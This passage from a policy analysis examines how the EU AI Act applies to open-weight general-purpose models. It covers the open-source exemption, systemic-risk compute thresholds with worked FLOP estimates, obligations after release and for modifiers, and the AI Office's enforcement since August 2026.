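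inno3 also complains of supposedly open models with restrictive terms, and names LLaMA and Mistral 7B-Instruct. The guidelines largely answer this point by denying the exemption to such licences. Mistral 7B-Instruct is a poor example in any case, because Mistral released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict how people use it. Meta can still call Llama open in its advertising, but it cannot use the label to avoid the two documentation duties.

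### How developers on Hugging Face have responded

Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, looked for signs that developers were reacting to the law. They collected the public models, datasets and demo applications created on Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026, a month after enforcement began. The collection included about 4.2 million repository cards (the pages on which owners describe their work), about a million discussions and over 70 million records of changes. They searched all of these for references to the AI Act, and two people classified each match by hand.

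Removing false matches and non-English text left 1,394 cards, 41 discussions and 132 changes. Only about one card in 3,000 mentioned the Act. In 1,129 of the cards that did, the owners claimed compliance or assigned responsibility for it, often in a sentence or two and without explaining how they complied. Some owners passed the responsibility to their users.

Only nine model cards included a claim that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. The owner of one model argued that it was not general-purpose because its training compute was below 10²³ FLOP. The conclusion may well be right, but the owner treated the threshold as part of the Act, when it comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

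Fifteen of the discussions alleged violations, but one user had started ten of them. Other users had reported that user as spam in three of the ten. In another discussion, the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two open image generators, said they had retired the models partly to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that many publishers may be silent because they rely on the open-source exemption, and warn that some may be wrong to do so. A general-purpose model with no licence or public usage information does not qualify for the exemption. They found that a third of the models had no card, and an earlier study they cite found that only 37.8% of models on the site declared a licence in machine-readable form.

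The researchers consider the gap between published models and documented compliance serious enough to need "immediate action", and want Hugging Face to check repositories automatically. Their count of mentions of the Act does not show that the gap is that serious, because a developer can publish a good training-data summary without naming the law. Most of the three million models on the site are also probably either too small to count as general-purpose or adaptations that used far less than a third of the original model's compute. Their owners have no duties under Article 53 and no reason to mention it.

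## Why open-source models with systemic risk are not exempt

A provider that publishes a model under an open licence loses the partial exemption if the model presents systemic risk. The last sentence of Article 53(2), available in the European Commission's *Article 53*, excludes such models, and Article 54(6) also denies them the relief from appointing an EU representative. The provider must therefore write both sets of documentation. Article 55 also requires it to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack.

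According to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, transparency and an open licence are not "a sufficient reason" to excuse the provider of a model with systemic risk from the Act's obligations. This fits the purpose of the exemption, because published weights and usage information can replace some of the paperwork that a closed provider has to write, but not a test of whether the model helps people carry out cyberattacks.

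### How a model enters the class

The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the level at which the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run, so the duty can arise months before there are any weights to publish. Estimates may be off by 30%, so a provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may already have exceeded the threshold.

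Early notice matters more for open models. Compliance measures may be harder to implement after an open-source release, according to a draft recital from the final negotiations that Castro reprints in *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI*.

With its notification, a provider may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, most obviously by submitting benchmark results showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission compares the model with those available at the time of notification, not with a fixed level of ability, so an open-weight developer some way behind the leading closed companies has a real argument. But the provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot base its argument on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards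 still has risks that need managing.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It weighs factors such as the model's benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. According to the criteria reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider with new reasons can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

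The registered-user test suits a paid online service much better than a file that anyone can download, because a company that runs the weights on its own computers may never register with the developer. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the US economy, but that much of this use was hard to track. The Commission would have the same difficulty measuring a model's reach in Europe, though it can designate a model based on its capabilities alone.

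### Which open models exceed the threshold

The table applies the formula of 6 × parameters × training tokens to three hypothetical models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Parameters | Parameters used for each token | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 400 billion | 400 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 1 trillion | 40 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | No |

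The trillion-parameter model is the largest but needs the least compute, because it uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. It would cross the threshold at about 42 trillion tokens, and the 70-billion model at about 24 trillion. 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese business site, therefore wrongly equates 10²⁵ FLOP with about 70 billion parameters.

Two older open-weight models are close to the second and third cases. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, released that December, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so its training compute was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Act therefore presumes systemic risk for Llama but not for DeepSeek-V3, although DeepSeek reported that its model outperformed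 Llama on most benchmarks.

It is harder to tell whether the open-weight models of 2026 exceed the threshold. 虎嗅网 names DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM-5.2 as Chinese models that Western companies were adopting, but gives no compute figures for them. Even where a developer publishes the size of its model and training data, the formula gives only a minimum. The Commission also counts later fine-tuning and the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data the developer discards. Outsiders rarely know these amounts, so a model with a formula estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ could easily be over the threshold.

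In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger "parent" model. The Commission does not count the parent's training compute toward the new model's total. The US House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. If so, some Chinese models may be more capable than their compute suggests, and the Commission would have to designate them individually as posing systemic risk.

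The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold may change. A note in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as "currently under review". There is a case for lowering it, because better training methods produce the same capabilities with less compute. There is also a case for raising it, because the Act is aimed at the most advanced models and the current threshold will include more and more models that are far less advanced.

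### What a provider can do once the weights are public

Open release hinders evaluation less than the other three duties. The provider keeps its own copy, and outside researchers can test the model without asking permission. But Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, pointed to studies showing that people can easily remove a model's safety layers once they can download it. For a serious evaluation, the provider would therefore also need to test versions with the safeguards removed, and to do so before release, while it could still decide not to publish.

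Reducing risk is much harder once a model's weights are public. A company that offers its model only through its own servers can block a dangerous user, filter requests or switch the model off. After publishing the weights, a company can issue a safer version and warn people about the old one, but it cannot make anyone stop using the old one. Most of the useful measures come before release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or offering the model as a hosted service for some months first.

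It can also forbid harmful uses in the licence as strictly as it likes, because it has no exemption to lose. This might deter companies but is unlikely to stop criminals.

The provider of an open model must track and report serious incidents, but it has no record of what happens on other people's computers. The duty presumably covers only what the provider can reasonably find out. It can set up a contact point, follow security bulletins and ask the companies that build on its model to report problems, but the AI Office will still hear much less about an open model than about a hosted one with the same number of users.

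The purpose of cybersecurity changes when a provider releases a model's weights. Before release, security is essential because a provider whose weights have leaked can no longer choose to keep them private. After release, nobody needs to steal the weights because they are free to download, but the provider still has to protect its unreleased models and should make sure that nobody replaces the official download with a tampered copy.

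On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This power works badly on open models. The provider could delete its repository and ask other sites to delete their copies. This would reduce new downloads, and law-abiding companies might stop using the model, but copies on private computers would continue to work.

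### When someone else modifies the model

The one-third rule for people who adapt a model imposes more duties when the model presents systemic risk. Anyone who modifies such a model using more than a third of its original training compute must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

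Very few people will reach this level. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the table, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, equivalent to training it on another 5 trillion tokens. By contrast, suppose someone removes its safeguards by fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁷ = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is less than a millionth of the original compute, so the person who made the model more dangerous would not normally count as its provider. The Commission could argue otherwise, because its underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third figure is only an indication of such a change.

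The Commission justifies the figure partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including small-scale fine-tuning by strangers. That is a heavy responsibility, but it probably belongs with the provider, since nobody else can act before the weights are released.

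Modifying a model can also take it over the threshold. If a company trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 9 trillion more tokens, it would add about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well over a third of the original compute. The Commission counts the compute used to produce any weights that a developer starts from, so the total would be just over 10²⁵ FLOP. The company would seem to have a model with systemic risk, although the original developer did not.

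Some developers may prefer to keep their models out of Europe. If a developer supplies a model outside the EU and clearly excludes the EU market, but another company builds the model into a system for that market, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. If the model has systemic risk, a European start-up could therefore be responsible for evaluating it despite not having trained it.

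### Arguments for stricter and lighter rules

Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina in Germany, thought the December 2023 deal was too lenient. He wanted to lower the threshold for systemic risk to 10²⁴ FLOP, to include the models then behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. He also questioned exempting open models up to 10²⁵ FLOP. He recommended a ban on releasing the weights of "quite highly-performing" models, such as those trained with 10²³ FLOP, because of the danger of malware and of biological and chemical terrorism. Developers would have been allowed to offer these models only through hosted access.

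Hacker's main argument, which is strong, is that fixing a fault once in the model is cheaper than fixing it a thousand times in the products built on it, and that the developer of an open model has only one chance to do so before copies spread. His threshold of 10²³ floating-point operations for the ban is much less convincing. The Commission now uses the same figure to identify general-purpose models, so the ban would have covered almost every open model that the Act regulates.

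He also cited a study by The Future Society, a think tank, that estimated compliance costs at roughly 1% of development costs for models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. This answers the complaint that the rules are expensive, but not that they might prevent publication, because the estimate leaves out what a developer loses if the only adequate way to reduce a risk is to keep the weights private.

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticized the deal, calling 10²⁵ FLOP "an arbitrary threshold not based on any specific known risk" and warning that regulators could later extend the systemic-risk class to many more open models. He was right that compute does not measure danger, as the comparison between Llama and DeepSeek-V3 shows. But regulators need some way to identify models before release, and a developer can calculate a model's training compute in advance but can only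 guess at the finished model's abilities.

Castro saw "no reason the rules should favor or penalize open-source business models", and he expected a company developing an open model on its own to face the same compliance work as a closed competitor. He was concerned instead about decentralised projects with no company behind them. The Commission has since said that the coordinator of a consortium will usually be the provider, which clarifies who must comply in such projects but leaves one participant with the legal responsibility.

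Few volunteer projects will face this problem at the level of systemic risk. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. An organisation that can raise this much can probably afford some safety testing. The open-source coalition of 2023 had itself proposed additional duties for models above a threshold.

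A better argument that the rule favours closed companies is that the duty to reduce risk is harder for open developers to meet, because closed developers can meet much of it with monitoring and filters after release. If the AI Office treated those measures as the standard, no open developer could comply. The rule's fairness to open developers therefore depends on whether the AI Office accepts careful work before release as a substitute.

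The permanence of open release also has benefits. 虎嗅网 reports that American export controls briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline worldwide in June 2026, which worried European companies that relied on foreign suppliers. Nobody can cut off a company that runs a downloaded model on its own hardware. This is a good reason to want capable open models in Europe, but they still need testing, because a company can keep using a dangerous model for just as long as a safe one.

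### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand information, access models for evaluation and require corrective measures. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These powers apply to both open and closed models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft of their models,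 how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. An open-weight developer would struggle with the last question, since it can monitor only the copies it hosts itself.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Those rules apply to open general-purpose models of any size, so a company may have received this request even if none of its models has systemic risk.

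The Commission has not named the companies that received its information requests. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that they are in the United States, Europe and Asia, so some may be Chinese. Euractiv asked five companies whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately. The five included Meta and Mistral, which have both released open-weight models. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explained that the requests are a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

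No provider of an open-weight model, Chinese or otherwise, is publicly known to have notified the Commission of a model with systemic risk or received questions about one. The Commission discloses little, so this is only weak evidence that none has. Some providers also have more time, including Meta, whose deadline for Llama 3.1 405B is 2 August 2027.

虎嗅网 reports that China's model developers are not among the roughly 190 signatories of an EU transparency code. That code covers the labelling of AI-generated content, so their absence does not show how they approach systemic risk. A separate code covers general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers that do not sign it must demonstrate compliance in other ways and can expect more requests for information.

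OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies publicly known to have received follow-up questions about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which The Future Society and others warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute. Open weights make these claims a little easier to check, because anyone can count a published model's parameters, but the calculation also depends on the number of training tokens, which only the developer knows for certain.
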